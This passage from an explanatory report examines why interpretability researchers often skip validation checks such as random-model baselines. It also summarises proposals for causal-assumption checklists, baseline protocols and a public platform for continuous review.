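The 51 additional issues are problems that a single reviewer missed, and some are matters of judgement, such as whether repeated code is redundant. The system reviewed each project three times and recorded a failure if any review found one, which tends to raise the number of failures. More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility test, but AI agents wrote two-thirds of the projects, so this isn't an estimate for published research.

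In one AI-generated study, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. This comparison was a suitable null baseline, but the study ignored the result and still claimed that the circuit was important. In a project written by people, on erasing knowledge from language models, the published code left out the probing analysis and the tests against attacks that the paper reported, so readers could not repeat those checks without rewriting the code for them.

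MechEvalAgent's checklist includes statistical significance, working code and whether a result holds on a new model. Its results therefore don't show how many of the projects used a randomized model or a control task.

### Why use may be uneven

Barez and colleagues propose judging methods on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people, but acknowledge that doing all of this could take too many resources in large studies. The five checks differ in how much work they require. Randomizing an image classifier and recomputing its saliency maps takes little work, whereas a random-model baseline for an SAE requires training a second SAE. Researchers probably skip the more demanding checks more often, but this is an inference.

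The evidence on how software affects the use of checks is also indirect. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53 per cent of respondents had chosen their explanation method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47 per cent because it was popular. Only 29 per cent mentioned rigorous research and testing. The survey did not ask how respondents chose validation checks, but if they choose them in the same way, checks included in ready-made tools such as Quantus should be used more than checks that are not.

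The survey did ask about difficulties, and 44 per cent of respondents said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. This is the best-documented reason for missing checks, at least among people who use explanation methods. *Unifying VXAI* covers hundreds of publications, so a shortage of tests is unlikely to be the problem. A newcomer may have more trouble working out which test suits a particular claim.

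Reviewers have limited time to ask for checks or repeat them. Bai and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and say that reviewers often lack the time or resources to run code. Their own experts needed 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than three for human-written ones. Bai and colleagues also note that leading conferences' checklists cover statistical significance and reproducibility. A paper can meet both requirements without a null baseline, and it is unknown how often reviewers ask for one.

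Finally, the field rewards new methods. In the count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 77 per cent of papers claimed a new method as their main contribution. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that checking existing work brings little prestige or career benefit, but they argue this in support of their own proposal and do not measure it.

The rewards for new work may also explain why researchers publish new checks more readily than they repeat old ones. Leading conferences accepted the critiques of SAEs by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, so a paper that introduces a check can succeed. A researcher who applies the same check to a new method gains less from a good result and may have to withdraw a claim after a bad one. This explanation is plausible, but none of the surveys tests it.

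Two recent papers say that researchers often leave out baselines. Barez and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey, write that many methods lack adequate comparisons with behavioural methods, random activations or individual neurons. Lan and colleagues list "missing sanity checks" among the field's common pitfalls, by which they mean not testing against random models, scrambled labels or shuffled weights. Neither paper reports how often this happens, and they share three authors, so they are not fully independent evidence.

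### Proposals for reporting and review

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
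5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

The paper on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 would have to state that the circuit contains all the pathways for the task, that patching does not activate other pathways, and that the difference between two names' scores captures the behaviour. Repeating the test with another kind of ablation could then help meet the fourth requirement.

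This proposal follows econometrics, where researchers are expected to state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. Disputes continue there, but critics know which assumption to challenge. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new section with standard phrases, and they want reviewers to look for real tests. Authors could also avoid the requirements by describing their findings without causal language. That would still be an improvement if readers understood the claim as weaker.

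Other proposals specify baselines. In their protocol, Barez and colleagues tell researchers to choose baselines before applying a new method. Their examples are random directions, individual neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and, where labels exist, supervised probes. They also tell researchers to report results on all five of the protocol's criteria, even when the results are unfavourable. For probes, they recommend reporting a control task and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits.

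*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes turning the comparison with a randomized network into a formal hypothesis test. In its probing experiments, the test removed some false discoveries and made other effects substantially smaller. At least one recent paper, *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, follows a similar rule itself and argues that anyone who claims to detect something with a trained SAE must first try a random dictionary.

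Checklists can catch faults only at submission, and many become apparent later. Lan and colleagues therefore propose continuous review on a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper. Much of this discussion, such as the LessWrong thread on SAEs and random transformers, already takes place on forums and social media, where it is scattered and easily lost.

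The platform would also record which evidence each claim depends on. If a later experiment refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. To encourage researchers to take part, it would credit partial contributions and let reviewers build a public portfolio. Guidelines would develop from these discussions and remain open to revision.

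Lan and colleagues expect some researchers to object that standards restrict creativity or come too early for a young field. They answer that the guidelines should be minimal and that meeting them should not count as proof of quality. In practice, the platform also needs many active users, which it does not yet have.

*Case Studies*, a web page on the validity of mechanistic claims, is a smaller project that shows what a public record of this kind might look like. It grades 13 well-known findings on a common set of criteria, marking each criterion as passed, partly met, weak, not applicable or not tested. For the indirect-object circuit, it lists specificity to the task as untested. The "not tested" grade is useful because papers rarely list the checks they left out. Because the page covers only well-known findings, it can't show how common such omissions are, but grading a random sample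 of papers in the same way could.
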